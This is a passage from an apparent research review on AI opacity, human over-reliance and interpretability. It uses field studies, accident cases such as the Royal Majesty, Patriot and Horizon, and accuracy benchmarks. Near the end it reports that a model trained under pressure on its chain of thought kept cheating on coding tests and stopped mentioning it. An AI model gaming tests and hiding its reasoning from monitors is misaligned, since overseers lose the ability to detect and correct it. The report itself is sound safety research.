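These results fit Fok and Weld's view that faithfulness matters less than verification for a single decision. Faithfulness matters more to people deciding whether to use a system at all. Suppose a police force learned from a model's reasoning that the model tended to repeat whatever opinion the officer had typed into the request. The force would have good reason to stop using the model, even if officers could check each answer against the case file.

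### Citations as a different kind of transparency

A citation lets the reader verify a claim without making the model any less opaque. This makes citations attractive for models that are opaque in principle, because it may be impossible to give an honest account of how those models work.

Citations work only if the cited document exists and supports the claim. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up. Kim and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and made statements that their sources didn't support. Kim and colleagues' own good results with Theta came from links they had reviewed first, and they warn that junk or broken links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

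Their own data show some sign of that risk. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although most of those answers were still wrong. Some participants wrote that links made a response more credible simply by being there.

A real document that supports the claim may itself be unreliable. In the fact-checking experiment, participants who couldn't see where a document came from often looked for statistics as a sign of credibility. Language models seem to have a similar weakness. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models gave more weight to sources that sounded methodical, but gave almost the same weight to impossible statistics as to valid ones. Step-by-step reasoning did not correct this. The model that cites a source and the operator who checks the citation could therefore both accept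 a badly flawed report because it reads like careful research.

One practical advantage of citations is that a regulator can check them directly. An inspector could look up every document cited in a random sample of a system's outputs and count how many exist and support the system's claims. Nobody can yet check the faithfulness of an ordinary explanation this directly.

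## Field studies and accident investigations

Field studies can show how working conditions affect people's reliance on AI. A radiologist who accepts a wrong output may miss a cancer, while a participant in an experiment loses a few cents or nothing. The radiologist also has a queue of patients, colleagues nearby and years of habit with the same software. But researchers can't assign these conditions at random, and they often lack the correct answers needed to calculate over-reliance.

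### Radiologists and three unexplained tools

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) describe ten months of observation at a large US teaching hospital, beginning in January 2019. They spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used neural networks that gave no reasons for their results. In each department, radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the software's result, and the two differed in most cases.

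| Department | What the software displayed | Evidence for checking it | What radiologists usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer) | Circles on a CT scan | Thin slices through the body, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Examined each circle and often changed their diagnosis |
| Breast (breast cancer) | Shapes on a mammogram | Eight images, earlier mammograms, the patient's record | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them |
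| Children's (bone age) | An age in years and months | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Looked again and kept their own answer |

When the AI circled something the chest radiologists had not noticed, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast to judge the spot's size and density, and compared the scan with earlier ones. One of them, Dr. T, found three circles in places he had considered clear. He checked each, rejected one, and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", though the radiologists examined the patient's lungs and learned nothing about the network.

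The breast radiologists each read more than 100 cases a day, spending under three minutes per case. Their software marked so many harmless spots that after several years they no longer thought the marks worth their time. The pediatric radiologists had welcomed their software, which in published tests agreed with specialists more than 95% of the time on whether a child's bone age was normal. In practice, its precise ages baffled them, because the textbook's standard images are a year apart. One doctor put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, and the software put it close to 10. She rechecked the X-ray and the textbook, found nothing new and kept her answer.

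The three AI tools that Lebovitz and colleagues studied were about equally opaque, and in two departments the radiologists mostly ignored them. They write that such users either accept or ignore AI results without reflection, but nearly all the cases they describe are of ignoring. If the ignored results were right, the problem was under-reliance, whereas lawmakers who cap opacity to prevent over-reliance expect operators of opaque systems to accept too much.

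The differences between departments make sense given how much effort a check takes and how likely it is to find an error. When the tool circles a spot on a lung scan, the radiologist knows where to look, and the scan holds plenty of further evidence about that spot. A radiologist given a bone age of 9 years 10 months has no particular spot to recheck and has already used the only X-ray. In the breast department, a second look often couldn't settle whether an abnormality was cancer, and radiologists hardly had time for one. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest similar reasons: whether the tool reduces doubt, how much time people have, and how rich their other evidence is. But the three departments differed in all of these at once, so the study can't separate their effects.

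The study also can't establish which judgments were right, because the hospital lacked full information on what later happened to patients. In one case, a radiologist ordered more images because of a worrying area that the mammogram software had not marked. A week later, a colleague reviewed the new images and judged the area benign. The software and the colleague may both have been right, or they may both have been wrong.

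The same doubt applies to the chest department. When the software failed one afternoon, Dr. V put a case aside to wait for its result, then reluctantly wrote her report without it. She may have been cautious because she knew the software sometimes finds what she misses, or she may have become dependent on it. Lebovitz and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists who regularly adopt AI results may reproduce the AI's errors.

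Heat maps already existed for the bone-age algorithm, but the hospital had not installed them. Lebovitz and colleagues would like hospitals to adopt more explainable tools. They expect explanations to make it easier for radiologists to engage with an AI result, but not to give them the time or willingness to do so. A hospital that added heat maps to its mammograms but kept the three-minute pace might see little change.

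### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016, a statistical model began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal reached 18, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

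The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did. The fault gave them a rare opportunity, because no ethics board would let researchers plant such errors in real cases. Most of the displayed scores in the 11,802 referrals they analyzed were right or nearly right.

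| What the worker saw | Was it right? | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Right or too high | about 30% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | almost 60% |
| "Mandatory" label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Only cases that should not have had it | 57% |

The workers had taken the model into account. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after introducing the model, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports that qualified for the mandatory label. Yet even when the fault made the displayed removal score more than 12 points too low, workers investigated cases that should have had the label about as often as cases that had it.

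The social workers' findings from their visits support those decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families who got the mandatory label by mistake. Before the model existed, they had investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for it, so the label probably led them to investigate some families they would otherwise have left alone. The need for a supervisor's approval may partly explain this, because it made disagreeing with the software harder than agreeing. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges in which the direction of an error had a different effect. When human mistakes had distorted the sentencing recommendations,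 judges tended to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were too harsh.

The screen showed only the score, without reasons or inputs, so an explanation can't have protected the children whose risk the score understated. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it helped that workers heard the call themselves, could open the county's records, and knew how to read those records from doing the job before the model arrived. The records still held the correct history when the model had received zeros. Because the study is retrospective, it can't show how much each factor contributed. Nobody knows whether staff hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

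De-Arteaga and colleagues see two ways an explanation could have changed the result. If the screen had listed the model's inputs, a worker might have noticed a zero where the records showed several earlier reports, and the county might have found the fault sooner. Or workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, making them more likely to miss children at risk. The second possibility is plausible, since people in the fact-checking experiment read less of the evidence when they had an explanation.

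Displaying the inputs would still be a sensible safeguard here. A worker can compare an input with the record in seconds, but not a statement about how strongly the model weighed it. The display would also expose a kind of error that the workers apparently missed when they corrected for many wrong scores one family at a time, without realising that the software was broken.

This fault was easy to resist, though, because the correct information was in another window at the same desk. If the inputs had been right but the model had been poor at predicting harm, the records would not have contradicted the score in this way. The "right" score in this study is also only what the model should have displayed, not a measure of the child's actual danger. Some recalculated scores also drew on records that had changed since the call, for example because the county had identified a different person as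 the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the zeros.

### The Royal Majesty and a missing satellite signal

Accident investigators work backwards from a failure. They can often establish what a screen showed and how the crew responded, but they don't examine all the voyages and missions on which trusting the machine was correct. Their reports therefore can't be used to calculate a rate of over-reliance, and any claim that a better display would have prevented an accident is a judgment about something that didn't happen. The three systems described below also followed rules written by people rather than learned from data. Operators and others lacked information about these systems because of poor displays, inadequate training or secrecy, not because the systems were too complex to understand.

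On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Her officers thought she was about 17 miles from there. Nobody was hurt. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

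The NTSB found that about 52 minutes after departure, the GPS antenna cable separated enough at its connection for the receiver to lose its signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot was not programmed to recognise the switch and kept steering by the estimate. For more than 30 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship off course while it appeared to be exactly on course.

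The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate, and according to the NTSB, a difference of more than 200 metres would have set off a loud alarm. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, the two positions drifted together and no such difference appeared. Nobody noticed that the check no longer provided the independent evidence that verification requires.

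The crew had independent evidence available on the bridge from a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land. The NTSB expected it to be reasonably accurate in those waters. A shallow-water alarm could also have warned the crew. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, they had left it set to zero instead of 3 metres, so it couldn't sound.

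The receiver also showed its status. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, an account on a boating website, describes a brief alarm that nobody noticed and a small "DR" on the display. The receiver's code for a missing satellite position, "SOL" (short for "solution"), was obscure enough that the NTSB explained it in a footnote.

The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge as the probable cause. Professional Mariner objects that this finding focuses on automation and neglects basic seamanship. The objection has some force, since a comparison with the Loran-C would have exposed the error whatever the GPS display looked like. But the NTSB also linked the officers' mistakes to the design of the bridge system and the layout of its displays, and it listed poor international standards for training and for testing such systems among the contributing factors.

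Of the possible limits on opacity, a clear status display best suits this accident. A large warning that the position no longer came from satellites would probably have been enough at some point in those 30 hours. An explanation of the autopilot's steering would not have helped, because the autopilot was correctly following the position it received. The receiver could also have included its mode in the data it sent to the autopilot. An autopilot that read the mode could then have sounded the alarm itself, which would have relied less on the officers.

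### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records that the battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

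Crews saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The computer misidentified the Tornado for two main reasons. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed, junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) said in a statement to Parliament. The Register (2004) quotes him as also blaming the "wide classification criteria" for anti-radiation missiles. The Patriot's criteria were broad enough to include a friendly jet returning home.

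A list of reasons beside the icon might therefore have made the crew more confident in the classification. The list could have included two true statements, that the target's flight path matched a missile's and that no friendly signal had come back. The classification would have followed from them. The mistake was in the criteria, and a crew could suspect it only if they already knew that friendly aircraft sometimes met those criteria.

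The crews also needed to know how rare real targets were. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The batteries also fired on two friendly aircraft, which is only about one in 20,000 friendly flights but 18% of the 11 engagements. A crew deciding whether to fire needs the 18% figure.

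The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft. US Central Command, in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures. If so, the crew's over-reliance resulted from Army policy rather than inattention.

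The F-18 case involved a different gap in knowledge. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot system since the late 1970s, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires unless someone stops it. The officer either didn't know this or had forgotten it, and the first available launcher destroyed the F-18.

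A display showing that the system would fire as soon as a launcher was ready might have saved that pilot. For the Tornado, training on failure modes looks more useful, if it covered the broad criteria and the unreliable transponders. Either could have failed, because crews had little time. Hawley also complains that automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control too, along with better transponders and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Better transponders and safe corridors would protect a pilot regardless of what the crew understood.

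People in the Army knew about the problem long before 2003. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. It grew less cautious after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and Hawley recalls warning developers the next year without effect. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case because he could have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, and the history he recounts supports him. A rule requiring documentation of the system's limits would have achieved little by itself, because the Army already had such guidance and stopped following it.

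### Faults the Post Office kept quiet

Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu built for the UK Post Office, was opaque mainly because people who knew of its faults did not disclose them. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 for its branches, many run by self-employed subpostmasters. Its errors made money appear to be missing. According to Lloyd's October 2026 Press Association report, *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, and some went to prison. By 30 September 2026, 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation.

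The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) found that the 2010 version of Horizon sometimes showed illusory gains and losses, and that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this. The inquiry has left the detailed evidence for a later volume. According to RTÉ, the inquiry also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known of the earlier version's faults but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when they prosecuted.

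Automation bias is a poor name for much of what happened in the Horizon case. An employee who knew that Horizon could show a false loss, and kept quiet, was not deferring to a computer. A court that accepted Horizon's figures without hearing of the faults may have reasoned sensibly from the evidence it had. Suppose that theft causes 20 shortfalls and software errors cause 10. A court that has heard only of theft will treat a shortfall as strong proof of guilt, though one accused person in three would be innocent. Warning the judge about automation bias would not have revealed that software errors also caused shortfalls.

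Of the three accident cases, this one offers the strongest argument that a limit on opacity, in the form of disclosure of known faults, would have prevented the harm. Explaining each balance would have helped less, because a faulty ledger can itemise a false loss as neatly as a real one. The itemised account would have helped a subpostmaster only if she could trace the false entry to its source.

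Who receives the disclosure also matters. If a duty like Article 13 of the EU AI Act had covered Horizon, Fujitsu would have had to describe the software's limits to the Post Office, where some employees already knew of them. A formal notice might have made the faults harder to deny, but it would not have reached the defendants. The Post Office relied on Horizon's data and used it in prosecutions, so it had a reason to withhold the notice. To protect subpostmasters, the law would have had to require that known faults be published or disclosed to anyone the Post Office accused based on Horizon's figures.

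## Measurements of what limits on opacity cost in performance

Publishing Horizon's known faults would not have made the software less accurate. Other limits on opacity may have drawbacks. If a rule allows only inherently interpretable models, a hospital may have to use a less accurate one. Explanations take up operators' time and attention. A developer who must keep a language model's reasoning readable may have to give up some ways of improving the model.

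### The claimed trade-off and Rudin's denial

Many writers on AI generally expect more readable models to be less accurate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, puts rule sets, decision trees and linear models at the readable end of a chart and deep neural networks at the accurate end. *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, a Brookings piece for policymakers, describes a frequent trade-off between performance and explainability.

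Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She points out that a well-known chart of this trade-off, from a US defence research agency, has no units on its axes and no data behind it. Her argument mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or number of arrests. She argues that on such data, if it is well prepared, neural networks and boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

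One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors. A machine-learning algorithm produced a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list and COMPAS had similar error rates.

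The short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries. The comparison suggests that the courts gained no accuracy from a secret formula, but COMPAS is weak evidence about complex models. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it.

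In Rudin's work on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model that satisfies

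error of the model ≤ lowest achievable error + a chosen margin.

If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 11% of the time. If there are many such models and they differ widely, some of them may be short enough to write on an index card.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this is likely. Models that differ only slightly from a complicated model in the set will predict almost as well. If the set is large enough to include all of them, it will probably include a simpler model, much as a smooth curve can run close to a wiggly one.

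Random variation in outcomes, or noise, tends to enlarge the set of models that perform close to the best. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on chance, so a very flexible model will fit random patterns in its training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler kinds of model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) calls the share of models that perform close to the best the Rashomon ratio, and this share is larger among the simpler kinds. It is then more likely that even simpler models with similar accuracy exist.

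The argument makes a simple model likely but doesn't find it. To find a short list of rules, an algorithm can minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best rule list is computationally hard in general, although the algorithm that produced the three-rule list took under a minute. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax". It falls on the developer, and Rudin considers it a smaller burden than using a flawed model for high-stakes decisions.

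The argument is much weaker when the data contain little noise and the true pattern is complicated. For example, chance plays no part in whether a photograph shows a chair, but the rule that connects millions of pixels to the word "chair" is very complex. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing.

### What a readable model revealed about asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

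*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a less accurate, rule-based system that had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that kept their death rate low.

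The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could correct it for asthma, but they didn't know what else the network had learned. It might, for instance, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too received prompt treatment. So the researchers chose logistic regression and accepted its lower accuracy.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They used a generalized additive model, which scores each feature and adds up the scores, so a person can see on a graph how the risk changes with each feature. Their version also scored ten pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for the better of two opaque models and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it nearly matched the best opaque model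 (0.7833 against 0.7835).

The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the graphs also showed that a history of chest pain or heart disease appeared to lower the risk, and the old neural network had probably learned this too. Nobody had suspected it because the rule-based system hadn't produced rules about chest pain or heart disease. With an additive model, a doctor can redraw the asthma graph or set it to zero.

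That repair would probably lower the model's measured accuracy, because asthmatic patients in the hospital's records did die less often, and a model that predicts this scores better on those records. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under the usual care, but not a doctor deciding on treatment. Some of the accuracy a hospital loses by choosing a readable model may therefore come from patterns that would mislead its doctors.

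The case is good evidence for letting developers and medical experts read a model before anyone uses it, but much weaker evidence that a readable model helps the operator. The additive model had 56 graphs, and a doctor admitting a patient at night is unlikely to go through them.

### Accuracy on tables

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured the trade-off in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using two public-policy datasets. One task was to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. Bell and colleagues compared three kinds of opaque model with four interpretable kinds, and assumed that the schools and assessors could handle only a quarter of the cases.

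| Task | Measure | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Accuracy on all cases | 89% | 88% | 77% |
| Pupils | Flagged cases that were correct | 77% | 77% | 20% |
| Houses | Accuracy on all cases | 89% | 88% | 75% |
| Houses | Flagged cases that were correct | 85% | 78% | 20% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed, but assessors who visited 1,000 houses chosen by the best opaque model would find 850 above the threshold, compared with 780 for the best interpretable one. How much an opacity limit reduces performance can therefore depend on whether an agency has to judge every case or only pick out the top ones. Bell and colleagues' interpretable models were all older types (decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression), so a modern additive model might have narrowed the gap.

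Larger comparisons suggest that the loss in performance is often small, but not always. INSEAD Knowledge reports a study of nearly 100 datasets in which an interpretable model could replace an opaque one with no loss of accuracy for almost 70% of the datasets. Billa and colleagues included no opaque models in their main comparison of 16 models, but they describe *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off.

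Developers of new interpretable methods report similar results. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) starts from a neural network trained to handle tables in general and changes its last step so that users can see how much weight each known case received. On 55 datasets, the opaque version was right 83.33% of the time and the inspectable versions between 82.79% and 82.88%, a loss of about half a percentage point. But a neural network still determines which cases count as similar, so users see only part of the computation.

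*XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. The best interpretable model came within about 0.02 of the opaque model XGBoost on six of the seven. On the remaining one, it scored 0.878 to XGBoost's 0.942. Logistic regression did well on some datasets but badly on others, scoring 0.358 on one where XGBoost scored 0.974. A regulator who allowed only classic linear models would therefore sacrifice far more performance than one who also allowed newer interpretable designs. Both of these papers test their authors' own inventions, which gives those authors a reason to show them at their best.

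Rankings make the trade-off look larger. TabArena is a public benchmark of 51 datasets, according to *Position* (2026). Its "improvability" figure is the percentage by which a method's error exceeds what the best method on each dataset achieves, measured relative to the method's own error and averaged over datasets. On one leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), carefully tuned linear models scored about 34%. A reduction of that size would bring a linear model's error from 0.15 down to about 0.10.

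This is a real disadvantage, but the figure exaggerates what a hospital would lose by giving up any particular opaque model. The comparison uses whichever method turned out best on each dataset, and nobody knows in advance which that will be. Even the leading system in the original *TabArena* (2025) had an improvability of 6.4%. A relative reduction also sounds larger than the same change expressed in percentage points, so opposing sides may be describing similar gaps.

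Some models called "interpretable" are still hard for people to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the graphs in many accurate additive models have such irregular contours that practitioners can't check them against what they know. His alternative uses only 15 graphs and limits each to a simple hill or valley. It was about as accurate as standard additive models on five of his six datasets. The exception was predicting bicycle rentals, where the form of the model substantially affected accuracy.

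| Model of bicycle rentals | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| Linear | 141.9 |
| Additive, single features only | 99.8 |
| Koike's model with 15 simple graphs | 66.0 |
| Additive, with freely shaped graphs for pairs of features | 49.4 |

The error of Koike's model was about a third higher than that of the most accurate additive model in the table, although both models would usually count as interpretable. The accuracy lost to an opacity limit therefore depends on how readable the model has to be, not just on whether it counts as interpretable.

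### Accuracy on images and text

There is less evidence that readable models can compete with opaque ones on images. Rudin describes networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. To identify a bird, the network might match its head to a typical head of a clay-colored sparrow and its throat to a typical throat. She reports that these networks were approximately as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. The matches are part of the computation rather than post hoc explanations. But a person still can't see why the network judged two throats to be similar, and that judgment may be mistaken. A result on birds also can't show how such a design would affect accuracy in reading hospital X-rays.

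For text, percentage points are a poor measure of the performance lost to strict limits on opacity. A model that adds up scores for individual words can sort film reviews into positive and negative, but it can't answer an open question about a patient's drugs or summarise a long record. No model simple enough for a person to follow can do those jobs, so a strict limit would remove the capability entirely. If regulators want people to use language models for such work, they have to rely on documentation, citations, testing or explanations that don't reveal the full computation.

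### How many errors readability has to catch

A less accurate model can still lead to better decisions if the operator catches more of its errors. Write *a* for the model's accuracy, *r* for the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *f* for the share of its right outputs that the operator wrongly overrides. Then

team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *af*.

In a yes-or-no task, *r* is 100% minus over-reliance, and *f* is under-reliance. The following invented example compares two models over 1,000 cases.

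| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy (*a*) | 92% | 90% |
| Errors the model makes | 80 | 100 |
| Share of errors corrected (*r*) | 10% | 40% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 72 | 60 |
| Right outputs wrongly overridden (*f* = 1%) | about 9 | 9 |
| Team accuracy | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The interpretable model makes 20 more errors, but the team using it makes 12 fewer. This advantage disappears if operators correct less than about 28% of the model's errors, or if reading the model makes them so suspicious that they override about 2.4% of its correct outputs instead of 1%.

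The larger the gap in model accuracy, the more errors operators have to catch to make up for it. The break-even points below assume that the opaque model stays the same.

| Accuracy of the interpretable model | Share of its errors operators must correct |
|---|---|
| 91.5% | 15% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 85% | 52% |
| 80% | 63% |

Operators can make up for a gap of half a point, like the one on the 55 datasets, by catching slightly more errors. To make up for a gap of seven points, they have to catch more than half of the errors. A safeguard can therefore reduce over-reliance and still leave more people with a wrong decision. If operators corrected 40% of the errors of a model that was 85% accurate, over-reliance would be 60% instead of 90%, but 90 errors in 1,000 cases would get through instead of 72.

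The example's weak point is its assumption that operators correct 40% of the interpretable model's errors. Seeing a simple model's weights lowered this share in the apartment-price experiments, while highlighted paths raised it on hard mazes. Because *r* can't be determined from the model alone, a benchmark can show how much an opacity limit reduces performance but can't measure the limit's benefits.

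Rudin proposes two rules that would limit the loss of performance. One would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The ban would not reduce model accuracy, but it would allow the opaque model in the example, even though the team does better with the interpretable one. The reporting rule seems easier to defend because it would replace a general argument about trade-offs with a measurement for the task at hand. A buyer could then ask whether operators using the interpretable model were likely to make up the difference in accuracy.

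### Explanations that leave the model alone

Post hoc explanations preserve a model's accuracy because they don't change the model. A hospital can add a heat map to its best neural network, and the network's accuracy, *a*, stays at 92%. This makes them attractive to companies, and to lawmakers who don't want to ban useful systems.

An explanation of an opaque model isn't guaranteed to be faithful to it. Rudin argues that if the explanation matched everything the model computed, users could discard the model and keep the explanation, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misleads people about the other 10%, and the operator can't tell which cases those are.

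An explanation can also predict a tool's outputs correctly but give the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may instead have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Using those factors wouldn't make its effects fair, but someone trying to correct the tool would need to know which factors it used.

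Readable formulas also help people add information that the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who could see the formula would know to consider this separately, while a judge who sees only a score may assume it is already included. Good documentation could also warn the judge without revealing the whole formula.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the stronger claim that opaque models in medicine turn computer-aided decisions into automated ones because doctors can't understand the reasoning. The chest radiologists are a counterexample, since they checked each circle their software drew even though it gave no explanation. The paper also warns that an explanation can give an opaque model undeserved authority. This warning fits the evidence better, since written reasons made the medical students more likely to accept wrong advice.

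A post hoc explanation that leaves a model's accuracy unchanged can therefore still make decisions worse by lowering *r*. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, accept that an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They think lawmakers should openly confront the choice between interpretability and accuracy instead of hoping that explanations will remove it.

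### Time and attention

Explanations take time to read, though the delays in experiments are small. At the tutors' rate of about four extra seconds per item, a radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day would need about seven more minutes. That may be worth it if it prevents a missed cancer, but her employer would have to give her the time. Some explanations save time instead, as in the strategy game and the simulated radiology task.

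Attention may be the more serious cost, since explanations drew some readers away from the evidence in the fact-checking experiment.

Bell and colleagues tested whether interpretable models were easier to understand than opaque ones. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. Each person used one model of each kind and tried to predict each model's output for a particular pupil or house and name the feature that most affected that output. There was no significant difference between the two kinds of model on either task, and participants found the interpretable ones more confusing.

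The displays may explain this. Everyone saw a general description of the model and its most important features. People with an interpretable model also saw a formula or a tree diagram, while some with an opaque model saw nothing more. In the education group, those who saw nothing more did best at predicting the output. Many people with a tree diagram assumed the feature at the top was the most important, even when it wasn't.

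Bell and colleagues admit that the question about the most important feature confused some participants, because it came with a single pupil or house but asked about the model as a whole. Predicting a model's output is also different from noticing that the output is wrong. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that a rule makes a model clear to its operators just by making the formula visible.

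### Keeping a language model's reasoning readable

For language models that reason in text before answering, the loss in performance arises during training. Developers usually improve such a model by having automated graders score its work and rewarding the behaviour that scores well. The graders could read the reasoning as well as the answer, penalising bad steps and rewarding good ones. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides its models' chains of thought from these graders.

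Choosing not to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning means giving up information that could help train it. Developers might accept this because a model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to stop writing it down without giving up the plan. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that this happened when they trained a model on coding tasks. A little pressure on the reasoning made the model more capable and better behaved, but with too much pressure it kept cheating on the tests and stopped mentioning this in its reasoning.

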